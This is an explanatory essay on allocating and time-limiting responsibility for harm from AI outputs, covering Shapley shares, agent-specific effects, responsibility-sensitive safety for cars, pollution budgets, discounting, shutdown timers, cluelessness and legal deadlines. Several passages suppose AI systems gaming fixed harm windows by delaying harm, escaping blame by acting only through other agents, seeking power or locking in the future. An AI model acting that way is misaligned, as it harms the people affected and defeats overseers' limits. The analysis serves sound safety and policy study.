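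A share of responsibility is only meaningful within its own case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) measures each player against the others in one game and warns against comparing the numbers across models. For example, each factory's share of the breach is one third whether the river is 2 units over the limit or 8.

Shares also depend on what counts as one system. Suppose the owner of a 4-unit factory replaces its AI system with two, each controlling 2 units. The river then stays within its limit if any of the four systems releases nothing, so each system is assigned a quarter of the breach. The owner's share rises from a third to a half, although the pollution hasn't changed. If two owners merged their systems instead, their joint share would fall from two-thirds to a half. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model could change its share by describing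 them differently.

For the batteries, let v be the number of fires over ten years beyond the 40 that the older design would have had. The AI design alone, with inspections, gives v = −5. The advice alone, with the older design, gives v = 0. Together they give v = 35. A but-for count attributes 35 fires to the designer, since the operator would otherwise have had 40 instead of 75, and 40 fires to the adviser, since inspections would have reduced the 75 to 35. These counts total 75, although the two systems together caused only 35 additional fires. The Shapley value gives the designer (−5 + 35)/2 = 15 and the adviser (0 + 40)/2 = 20.

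According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Ferey and Dehez found in 2016 that the Shapley value gives reasonable results in this kind of case, where the damage one party causes depends on what someone did earlier. The paper also reports the philosopher Cooper's objection that a group's moral responsibility can't always be divided among its members. A more practical objection for a safety limit is that the figures of 15 and 20 would be the same whether the designer's manual had insisted on inspections or had never mentioned them.

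### Capping the group and giving each system a budget

Dividing a harm among the systems that produced it doesn't limit the harm. If a regulator allowed each factory 3 units of attributable excess, all three could release 6 units and comply, because each one's share of the excess would be 2.67 units, but the fish would still die. Compliance gets easier for each system as more systems share the excess.

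To protect the fish, a regulator can instead cap the total released and give each factory a budget, so that the budgets add up to no more than the cap. If the cap is 10 units, three factories with equal budgets can each release 3⅓. The river is safe if every factory stays within its budget. An inspector only has to measure what each factory releases and doesn't need to know what would have happened without that factory.

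When the factories release equal amounts, each exceeds its budget by its Shapley share of the excess. The results differ when releases are unequal. If the factories release 9, 9 and 2 units, the one releasing 2 is within its budget and has done nothing wrong, but its Shapley share of the excess is 1 unit. The budget seems fairer here, and the factory's owner knew the rule in advance.

Budgets waste capacity when one factory uses less than its allowance, although owners could trade the remainder. A new factory also needs a budget, which has to come from a reserve or from the other factories' budgets. The arrangement covers only the systems that the regulator has authority over. If a fourth factory across the border releases 9 units, the cap for the other three has to shrink to 1.

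Regulators can also divide a limit on probability among systems. Suppose society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from 1,000 systems together. Holding each system to one in a billion is enough, because the chance of at least one disaster is never larger than the sum of the separate chances, even if the systems tend to fail at the same time.

But the sum covers only disasters that one system can cause alone. If a verifier tests each of the 4-unit factories with the other two switched off, the chance of a breach is zero every time. The verifier instead has to assume that the other systems use their full budgets, and it has to know how the effects combine. Pollution in the river adds up, but bleach and acid, which are each fairly safe in a closed cupboard, release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. If one AI system stocks a building with bleach and another stocks it with an acidic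 cleaner, separate limits on litres won't help much, so somebody has to check the combination.

### Tracing an action through other agents

AI systems often respond to one another, so part of an action's effect comes from what other agents do next. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues developed a way to measure that part. Their main example is a hospital patient with sepsis. At each step an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the patient dies, and a simulation suggests that a different recommendation would have saved them. That recommendation may have been a better treatment, or it may have been so poor that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a good one. The AI's actual recommendation was clearly the worse of the two only in the first case.

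The definition uses three versions of events.

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI makes the recommendation it actually made, and events unfold as they did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1, while the AI's own later actions stay as in version 2.

The effect through the clinician is the probability of survival in version 3 minus the probability in version 2. More generally, for a set N of chosen agents, an alternative action a, an outcome y and a record τ of what happened,

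effect through N = P(y in version 3 | τ) − P(y in version 2 | τ)

The agents in N behave as if the alternative action had taken place, and everyone else behaves as they really did. Version 2 is what happened, so its probability is 1 or 0.

The path-specific effect that Farquhar and colleagues use to remove bad incentives compares only two versions of events. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can give the wrong answer when agents react to each other repeatedly. In their simulations, a path-specific measure of the effect through the clinician was nonzero even when the clinician accepted every recommendation, while the agent-specific effect was correctly zero.

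In one of two sets of tests, six simulated agents moved through a small network and tried to end up with two agents at each of three exits. Agent i moved at random with probability 0.05 × i and otherwise followed a common rule. The researchers collected 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions that would each have had at least a 75% chance of turning failure into success. They knew the true causal model, so they could check their estimates. Errors of up to 0.05 in the assumed probability of random movement made the estimates only slightly less accurate.

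The other test used a sepsis simulator with eight treatments, made up of combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. A parameter set how far the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the effect through the clinician fell, reaching zero at complete trust. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect through the clinician above 0.75. So most of the harm from a recommendation often depended on how the clinician would have reacted.

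Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, went on to divide an action's whole effect. They proved that

total effect = effect through all later agents − reverse state effect

The reverse state effect is the change in outcome if all the agents had responded to the alternative action but the world's physical state had not. Subtracting it leaves the part that travels through the physical state, such as the patient's blood pressure. The Shapley value then divides the part that travels through agents among them. It is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more.

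In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's advice to use ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. Overriding the AI and giving a drug to raise blood pressure would have had an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 54.4% came from changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% from changes in what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI couldn't be expected to predict its responses. On that view, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision, and the rest depends on how the AI would have reacted.

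The analysis was repeated for 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The effects through the clinician and through the AI, measured separately, didn't add up to the joint effect, and the discrepancy was as large as 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who wants to attribute harm to advisers. A language model tells two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model then sent that robot to the green delivery point. The robot was assigned the whole effect and the model none, because the model can change the world only through the robots. This is a reasonable description of who moved the object, but using it as a rule for a physical outcome bound would excuse any system that only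 gives instructions. Any rule that ignores people acting on an output has the same loophole.

These methods require an analyst to know each agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and to assume that no hidden factor affects several agents at once. They also assume noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order, and a larger random draw never moves the variable down that order, whatever the situation. Any set of observations is compatible with this assumption, so data can't show that it's false. But when Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used the wrong order in the network test, their estimates could be far off. In the sepsis test, five random orders produced similar patterns, which is encouraging, but nobody knows the true answer there.

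AI agents are easier to study than clinicians in one respect, because a developer can rerun its own agent thousands of times to learn the agent's policy. But competitors rarely give each other this access, and an update can suddenly change the policy. The calculation also takes more computing as the number of agents and time steps grows. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a few agents and a few dozen steps, which they think is realistic for a clinician working with an AI, but it is unrealistic for a market with thousands of trading systems.

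### Fixing fault in advance

Traffic rules set out beforehand what each driver must do, and a driver who breaks them is at fault, so responsibility for a crash can be settled without simulating every other driver. The best-developed version of this for machines is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They assumed reasonable limits on what other drivers will do, instead of the worst those drivers physically could do.

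The safe gap between a car and the one in front of it is the longest distance the rear car may need to stop, minus the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The rear car's calculation assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and doesn't reverse. During the response time, the rear car covers up to 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches up to 23 metres per second. It then needs up to 23²/8, or about 66.1 metres, to brake to a stop. The front car can stop in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 62.6 metres.

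Once the gap falls below that distance, the situation is dangerous, and both drivers have duties. The rear car may accelerate by at most 3 for one second and must then brake by at least 4 until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8. If the rear car brakes at only 3 and hits the front car, the rear car is responsible. If the front car brakes at 10, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that accelerated at 3 for the full second and then braked at 4 would hit it despite responding properly, so the front car would be responsible.

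Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars that follow these rules never collide. In their proof, a car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has fully stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for cars travelling one behind the other.

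In heavier traffic, a car works out its duty towards each other car separately and follows the strictest one. The duties don't conflict, partly because the rule never requires a car to speed up to get away from the one behind. This makes RSS well suited to outcomes with several causes. After a ten-car pile-up, investigators only need to find out which cars broke the rules, not what would have happened without a particular car. The safe gap is much like a pollution budget in that each car can keep to its own limit, and the limits together prevent the harm.

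RSS identifies which car failed to respond properly, so the claim in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) that it can't assign responsibility for past events seems too strong. The paper's reason is that RSS doesn't model the philosophical concept of responsibility. However, RSS doesn't measure how much each car contributed. The paper's alternative measures how far one agent's movement reduces the actions open to another, without needing probabilities for what either will do.

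### Avoidable crashes that are someone else's fault

A car that follows the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model can still crash. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which restates the model formally, proves only that such a car won't be responsible for an accident. It adds that once delays are considered, two cars may disagree about the moment the danger began, and it isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment.

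In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a crossing on a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the car is already too close, it hits the pedestrian and "is not responsible". A driver who had slowed down on seeing the pedestrian edge towards the kerb might have avoided the collision.

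RSS requires a car to make an evasive manoeuvre if another car has failed to respond properly and the manoeuvre would prevent a crash. The manoeuvre must stay within the limits on braking and acceleration and respect the car's duties to everyone else. This duty begins only when the situation is dangerous, so it doesn't cover crashes that only earlier caution could have prevented.

That is a poor way to count deaths, though it may be a fair way to allocate blame. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars kills 300 pedestrians a year who cross on red, and careful human drivers on the same roads would have killed 100. Under RSS, the fleet could be responsible for none of the deaths. A but-for comparison with the human drivers would show about 200 extra deaths.

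Researchers can test separately whether a crash was avoidable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a simulated collision with the other car's movements held fixed to check whether the tested car could physically have avoided it. Trying every possible response is impractical, so the method tries one braking policy along the car's original path. If braking prevents the crash, it was avoidable, but swerving might have prevented some of the remaining crashes, so the method's count of avoidable crashes is a minimum.

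Some crashes are nobody's fault. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), from a project independently checking RSS, found that the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows the rules. If an icy patch cuts the rear car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s² in the worked example, the safe gap roughly doubles to 129 metres, so a car correctly following at 65 metres is now in danger. The car could allow for ice everywhere, but then it would keep 129 metres back on dry roads too.

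### Where responsibility-sensitive safety stands in 2026

Mobileye still builds its cars' decision-making on RSS. The company aims for the driving policy, the part of the software that selects the car's actions, never to cause an accident. It treats perception errors, such as failing to detect a car, as a separate problem with its own failure rate. In June 2026, Mobileye announced that it would start its own robotaxi business in an American city in 2027 (Mobileye, 2026). It had previously supplied the technology to other companies.

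The RSS model also influenced the IEEE standard on what automated cars may assume about other road users. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that the standard's writers drew on RSS among other early research and presented the result to American, Chinese and UN officials. The approved draft of an amendment covering more scenarios and more kinds of road user was on sale by May 2026, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026). The working group's eight active voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye. The standard doesn't cover perception or prediction errors, so a car that fails to detect a cyclist can still comply with it.

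New UN rules on automated driving instead require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported in June. The draft that a UN working party adopted in January set the standard at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A careful driver often brakes for somebody else's mistake, so this test can cover avoidable crashes excused under RSS. It is also vaguer, because somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done.

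### Duties for other AI systems

The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* presents RSS as a practical example of guaranteed safe AI. It argues that safety among many agents can only mean that an agent's own behaviour doesn't cause harm, not that no harm occurs. It concedes that this definition is too weak for some systems. Under it, an AI system that explained how to make a bioweapon would only have enabled someone else to cause harm, so such a system needs a stricter rule.

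For the batteries, a regulator could set duties for both systems. The designer would have to keep fires below the older design's rate as long as the operator follows the manual, and state accurately which inspections are necessary. The adviser would have to read the manual before recommending any cut in maintenance. If the manual required inspections for ten years and the adviser ignored it, the adviser would be responsible for the 40 fires that inspections would have prevented. If the manual wrongly said that inspections could stop after year 5, the designer would be responsible for them. Assigning responsibility this way doesn't require a Shapley value or a model of how the other system behaves.

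The duties have to be good enough that harm is rare when everyone follows them. On a straight road, this can be proved from physics. Battery engineers would have to rely on tests of how cells age, and those tests could miss something. If the cells corroded in a way that neither the designer nor the adviser could have foreseen, the resulting fires would not count against either of them, but would still count toward a cap on the total number of fires.

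## How long after an output its effects are counted

The AI-designed battery causes fewer fires than the older design for its first five years and more after that. Whether it meets a limit on fires therefore depends on how long its fires are counted.

| Time window | Fires with the AI design | Fires with the older design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 years | 15 | 20 | −5 |
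| 6 years | 27 | 24 | +3 |
| 10 years | 75 | 40 | +35 |

A regulator who allowed up to ten extra fires would approve the design if effects were counted for six years but reject it if they were counted for seven, because the number of extra fires would then reach 11.

A fixed deadline also gives an AI system an incentive to delay harm. Under a five-year limit, a battery that never catches fire scores no better than one that catches fire when its seals fail in year 6, and the one with weak seals may be cheaper to make. A ten-year limit would create the same incentive to delay harm until year 11.

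A rolling limit avoids this by capping the extra fires in any twelve months for as long as the batteries are in use. With a cap of five, the AI design would comply until year 6, when there would be eight extra fires. By then the operator would already have installed 10,000 batteries, so a rolling limit prevents fires only if the verifier forecasts fires over the batteries' whole service life before they are installed, or if the regulator can order a recall.

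### Horizons, discounting and rollouts

A fixed horizon counts every effect up to time T in full and ignores everything later. The right length depends heavily on the product. American crash-reporting rules for automated driving cover crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the system being active, but that window would be too short for a battery.

Discounting instead gives later effects less weight. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, a fire k years after the first year has weight γ^k. With γ = 0.95, the AI design's 35 extra fires over ten years count as about 23, and with γ = 0.9 they count as about 15. The total stays positive unless γ is below about 0.66, so a moderate discount doesn't hide the later fires the way a five-year horizon does by leaving them out. With a moderate discount, there is also little to gain from delaying a fire by one year.

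The weakness of discounting is that it gives distant catastrophes almost no weight. With γ = 0.95 per year, a death in 100 years has a weight of about 0.006, so a system limited to 100 discounted deaths could kill almost 17,000 people a century from now. Economists discount future money partly because people can invest money today and have more later, but nobody can do that with lives. Uncertainty is a better reason to give distant events less weight, but a world model's probability estimates already include it.

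Whichever limit the designer picks, the verifier also has to assume something about what the system does during the window. An inaction rollout assumes the system takes no further action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. A one-step comparison misses the break because the vase is still intact after the first step, and in later comparisons it is already on the belt whether or not the agent acts. An inaction rollout from the original action detects the break because it continues until the vase has broken.

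The verifier must also decide when to compare the two futures. A method that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 compares them at a single later step. This is simple to compute, but a check made while the vase is still on the belt finds nothing wrong, and a later check still misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up all the later steps, with declining weights. If V_k is the value of the state k steps into the rollout, the value of the whole rollout is

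(1 − γ) Σ γ^k V_k

where k runs from 0 to infinity. Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. A vase that stays safe gives a total of 1, and a vase that breaks after m steps gives 1 − γ^m, so the penalty is γ^m. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps, 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500.

Krakovna and colleagues have a shortcut for computing this sum, but it works only in a deterministic world, where each state has one possible successor if the agent does nothing. Their own off-switch test was not deterministic, so they could not use the shortcut there. Rollouts can also overstate harm because they leave out anything the system would do later. For example, a rollout from the day the battery design is published would omit any warning the designer would have sent in year 6.

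### How guarantees weaken with time

A longer window also weakens what a verifier can promise, because a proof about the world model applies to the world only while the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose the verifier proves that a system meets its specification for n time steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. (Here ε is the chance of a modelling error, not the probability of disaster that society tolerates.) The model is right for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, for two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The system therefore meets the specification in reality with probability at least

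(1 − ε)^n

The table gives this probability for two daily error rates.

| Time window | ε = 0.001 a day | ε = 0.000001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | 99.997% |
| 1 year | 69% | 99.96% |
| 5 years | 16% | 99.8% |
| 10 years | 2.6% | 99.6% |

These are minimum figures, because a modelling error doesn't have to hurt anybody. A system with a 2.6% guarantee may well be safe, but the proof no longer gives a regulator much reason to think so. To support a one-in-a-million limit over ten years in this way, the daily chance of an error would have to be below about one in 3.65 billion. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that figure for a model that includes maintenance crews.

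Multiplying the probabilities assumes that ε limits the chance of an error on each day given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error on each day, the guaranteed probability over n days falls to 1 − nε. If ε is 0.001, that is 63.5% for one year. For ten years it is below zero, so there is no guarantee.

The formula works better for errors that could arise on any day because the world has changed, for instance when operators start using the batteries in a new way. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI developers should expect such changes, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. The formula is less suited to a mistake about how battery cells age, which is in the model from the first day but has no visible effect until the cells are old. A short window can therefore make a model with such a mistake look good.

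One response is to renew the guarantee at short intervals and have the system shut down or switch to a safe mode if it fails verification. A shorter period also makes the proof easier. But the guarantee still becomes less reliable over time unless the reviews find and correct errors in the model. At an error rate of 0.001 a day, a single 30-day guarantee has at least a 97% chance of holding, while the chance that twelve in a row all hold is only about 70%.

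Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time as an achievable early goal. A battery design outlasts the system that produced it, so the equivalent might be an operating permit that expires every two years unless the operator retests a sample of the cells.

### Objectives that end on a set date

A time limit can also apply to the system's objective. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. People could then change course at regular intervals, as long as the safety specification had kept most of them "physically and mentally intact". The timer would also make seeking power less useful to the system, because it would have to benefit from that power before the timer ran out.

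Dalrymple has also offered time-bounded objectives as a backup defence against an AI system locking in the world's future. A critic of guaranteed safe AI worried that a very cautious system would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path it calculated to be least harmful. Dalrymple replied that doing nothing was the most likely failure. His main defence against lock-in is to penalise the system for settling more facts about the future than it needs to. Keeping catastrophes below one per thousand years, for example, shouldn't require deciding where everyone lives. If the penalty failed, an objective with an end date would at least give the system no reason to control what happened afterwards.

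The critic answered that a time-bounded objective also seems to give up any guarantee about what happens after the deadline. A system could meet its objective perfectly and leave behind something that kills people a day later. The critic also had doubts about the penalty, because there are many things about the future that people want settled but no safety specification mentions.

A system's objective can end after a month while the verifier counts harm from its outputs over ten years. The critic's point about the deadline holds only if both periods have to be the same. The short objective removes most of the system's reason to accumulate power, and the ten-year count still includes delayed harm. As long as the verifier measures harm relative to inaction, the system can always comply by doing nothing, so it doesn't need to lock the world into a safe path. It may still have a reason to restrict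 how people use its outputs during those ten years, for instance with the strict inspection contract.

The specification can also include a condition on the system's state at the deadline. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) for cars works without a deadline because each proper response brings the cars back to a safe gap or a full stop, from which the same safety argument applies again. For the batteries, a specification could require that at the end of year 10 every battery is either out of service or in good enough condition to pass the same test for another ten years. This stops a designer from passing the test with batteries that are about to fail, though modelling errors can still accumulate.

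### Butterfly effects and coarse descriptions

Counting effects with no time limit would remove the deadline problem, but it would also include every butterfly effect. In a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, an output might eventually change who every victim is. Comparing, person by person, who dies with and without the output would then attribute all 10,000 deaths a year to the system, even though the total hasn't changed.

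The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more coarsely. If the verifier compares the number of road deaths in each region and year instead of the names of the victims, the difference in this example is zero. Naiff and Goel point out that the coarse description has to reflect what people care about. They discuss an argument about an AI system whose actions push the Earth very slightly to one side, which greatly changes the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A list of large objects such as mountains, planets and galaxies is coarse enough to ignore individual atoms, but it still doesn't reflect what people care about.

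A bound on deaths or fires has an advantage over a penalty on every kind of change, because it specifies which outcomes matter. It still requires a choice of how finely to count them. In a single national total, 500 extra deaths in one town would be cancelled by 500 fewer elsewhere, while a list of the names of the dead would include butterfly effects again.

Naiff and Goel also recommend counting only impact that someone can predict. This works better than a deadline in some respects, because predictability depends on the kind of effect as well as on the delay. Engineers can forecast corrosion in year 8 much better than they can forecast who will walk past a battery next Tuesday. But the rule has to specify whose predictions it uses. If it uses the developer's, fewer fires will count as predictable for a developer that never studies how its batteries age than for a careful one. The verifier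 should therefore use its own model, based on what a competent investigation would have found.

Some critics go further and argue that chaos makes accurate world models impossible in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. They add that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, it should be predictable enough to model them. That is a good answer for deliberate takeovers, but it barely applies to slow accidents, since cells can corrode without anyone planning it.

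### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers faced the problem of unlimited time windows before AI researchers did. Consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, sets no limit on how long after an action its effects count. In a standard example, a doctor saves a pregnant woman's life, and centuries later Hitler is born as one of her descendants. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are ignorant of most of the consequences of anything they do, so consequentialism can't tell them how to act.

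The usual reply is to look at expected consequences instead of actual ones. *The Cluelessness Objection* sets out Lenman's distinction between an action's visible consequences, which people can know something about, and its invisible ones, which they can't. If there is no reason to think the invisible consequences are more likely to be bad than good, they cancel in expectation, and the visible benefit of saving a life decides the matter.

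This reply helps less with a physical outcome bound, because the bound limits the probability of a large harm, not the average harm. Suppose the invisible effects of an output are equally likely to cause or prevent 10,000 deaths over the next few centuries. Their expected contribution to the death toll is zero, but the probability of more than 100 extra deaths is 50%. With an unlimited window, a rule that allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of that much harm would reject this output and nearly every other. The verifier has to either exclude the invisible effects or average over them before checking the threshold.

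The cancelling step is itself controversial. It relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. Critics show that the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed. If someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, its cover is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one half for red. But it is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, which suggests one fifth.

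Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that the principle is sound in simple cases, such as (probably) lifting a finger, where an action could have unforeseeable effects in either direction and nothing favours one over the other. In complex cases, there are real arguments on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Many AI outputs look more like complex cases. For example, cheaper grid batteries could save lives by preventing blackouts and cause deaths by increasing mining, and there is no good reason to assume that these effects cancel out.

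*Clues for Consequentialists* offers a more practical reply based on statistics. People can have good evidence that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if they can't trace the consequences of a single act. A regulator could apply this by keeping records for whole classes of output, such as all AI-designed batteries, and basing limits on those records. This approach needs a long record, so it is least useful for new kinds of output.

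*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a different essay with the same title as Lenman's, argues that even if people couldn't reliably track invisible consequences, that wouldn't show that those consequences don't matter. This may be a good defence of a moral theory, but it doesn't help a verifier, because a limit that nobody can check won't prevent a death today or in the year 2500, even though both matter equally.

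### The paralysis argument

Unpredictable effects are a bigger problem for rules that give harm more weight than benefit. Unruh (2023) writes in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences* that many people think the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, other things being equal. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* contrasts an organ-harvesting case with letting one person drown to save three, which seems permissible.

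*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that this view leads to an absurd conclusion. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) illustrates it with a drive to the cinema. The drive slightly alters the traffic, which changes when some people conceive children and therefore who exists in later generations. As a result, some people die in car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others avoid crashes that would have.

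A consequentialist can treat the two groups as cancelling out. But if harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, and the drive is expected to harm x people and spare x others, the result is

x − (1 + λ)x = −λx

This is negative for any λ above zero, and it becomes more negative as the disturbance grows. The benefit of a night at the cinema can't outweigh it. The conclusion, as *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) summarises it, is that people should try to do as little as possible.

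A gross bound with an unlimited window has the same problem in a more severe form, because it gives no credit for the people spared. A person can object that staying at home also affects traffic, but an AI system that does nothing scores exactly zero, because the rule compares its outputs with inaction. The verifier would therefore reject everything except inaction.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several replies and prefer to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. On this view, people who do enough good may act despite the harm they will cause. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* lists the alternatives as staying paralysed or changing some core part of one's moral view. MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred reply would be dangerous in an AI system because it would let the system justify present harm with predicted benefits to future generations,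 the kind of trade-off a gross bound is meant to prevent.

A path rule could also exclude the later harm because it passes through other people's decisions, such as how fast they drive. But the same rule would exclude harm that a system causes by manipulating people.

A better approach is to average over luck before looking for victims, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose for Russian roulette. The drive to the cinema doesn't noticeably raise any identifiable person's chance of dying, so by this test it harms nobody. A battery that fails on damp coasts raises the risk for people living there, even if nobody can predict which of them it will burn. Counting increases in risk for groups fixed in advance therefore avoids paralysis without ignoring slow harm. But it means giving up the stricter idea that every victim counts, however unpredictably the harm reached them.

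### Time limits in law

Lawmakers have long had to decide when to stop looking for consequences, and their time limits serve several purposes. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model bill for American states. Tsalidis (2026) published it in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* on 24 July 2026. The bill would make developers of the largest AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. It has three separate time limits.

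The bill treats harm as catastrophic if it reaches 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, either in one event or from the combined operation of a developer's models over any twelve-month period. The period can start on any date, so deaths in two different calendar years count together if they fall within the same twelve months. But a model that caused 99 deaths in every twelve-month period would never reach the threshold for deaths, even after causing 1,980 over 20 years.

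The five-year limit applies to developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. These developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release and results from any use of the weights or of models derived from them. If someone used such a model to design a pathogen in year 4 and released it in year 6, the deaths would fall outside this provision. The limit gives developers some certainty about a product they can't recall, but the weights don't become safer after five years, and people may by then have found better ways to use them. The bill sets no similar period for models that developers keep on their own servers.

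The bill would give victims six years to sue from the day they discovered the injury, or reasonably should have. This protects people whose illness develops slowly. The bill also excludes developers whose contribution was too "temporally or functionally remote" for any reasonable court to treat it as a proximate cause, but it doesn't specify a number of years.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, combines a discovery rule with a final deadline. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include a software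 update or an AI system's continued learning, starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. A model that is frequently modified in this way might therefore never reach its deadline.

Most of these limits restrict who can sue and when, without changing what caused the injury. A manufacturer whose product burns someone after eleven years still caused the burn, but the victim can no longer claim under the directive. A regulator could set a similar deadline for compensation claims and still count fires that happen after it when deciding whether to approve the next design.

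The old year-and-a-day rule in English common law resembles the time window in a physical outcome bound, because it determined whether a death counted as a killing at all. An attacker was guilty of homicide only if the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. Doctors could once rarely show that an old wound had caused a death, so the rule kept very uncertain cases out of court. It became harder to defend as medicine improved, since doctors could trace causes over longer periods and keep badly injured people alive past the deadline.

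Parliament abolished the year-and-a-day rule for England and Wales in 1996, although prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent if the death comes more than three years after the injury. Tennessee's highest court abolished the state's version in a case where the victim had died about 15 months after a stabbing, and the US Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2001. The same reasoning supports reviewing the time window for AI outputs as forecasting and investigation improve. Fire investigators can already examine a ten-year-old battery, so a five-year window for batteries would leave out fires whose cause they could often establish.

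## Near and remote causes in law and in ordinary judgement

Courts usually decide whether a result is too remote by looking at how the harm came about, and rarely need a time limit. They first ask whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, generally by applying the but-for test. If it was, they ask whether it was also a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to support liability.

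The but-for test alone counts far too many things as causes. A murderer's grandparents are but-for causes of the murder, and so are the people who mined the iron for the knife. Closeness in time and place matters less to whether a cause is "proximate" than the word suggests. A manufacturer can be liable for brakes that fail years after they left the factory, while a pedestrian whose bright coat distracted the driver a second before the crash is not liable.

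A world model can in principle calculate cause in fact, because that only requires simulating events with and without the output. Proximate cause also involves a judgement about which results someone can fairly be held responsible for. For a physical outcome bound, that judgement would have to be written down before the verifier starts work, and the tests that courts have developed are an obvious place to look for one.

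### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

Under the foreseeability test, people are liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position could have expected. In *The Wagon Mound*, a leading case from 1961, a ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge had found that the crew could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council held that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire.

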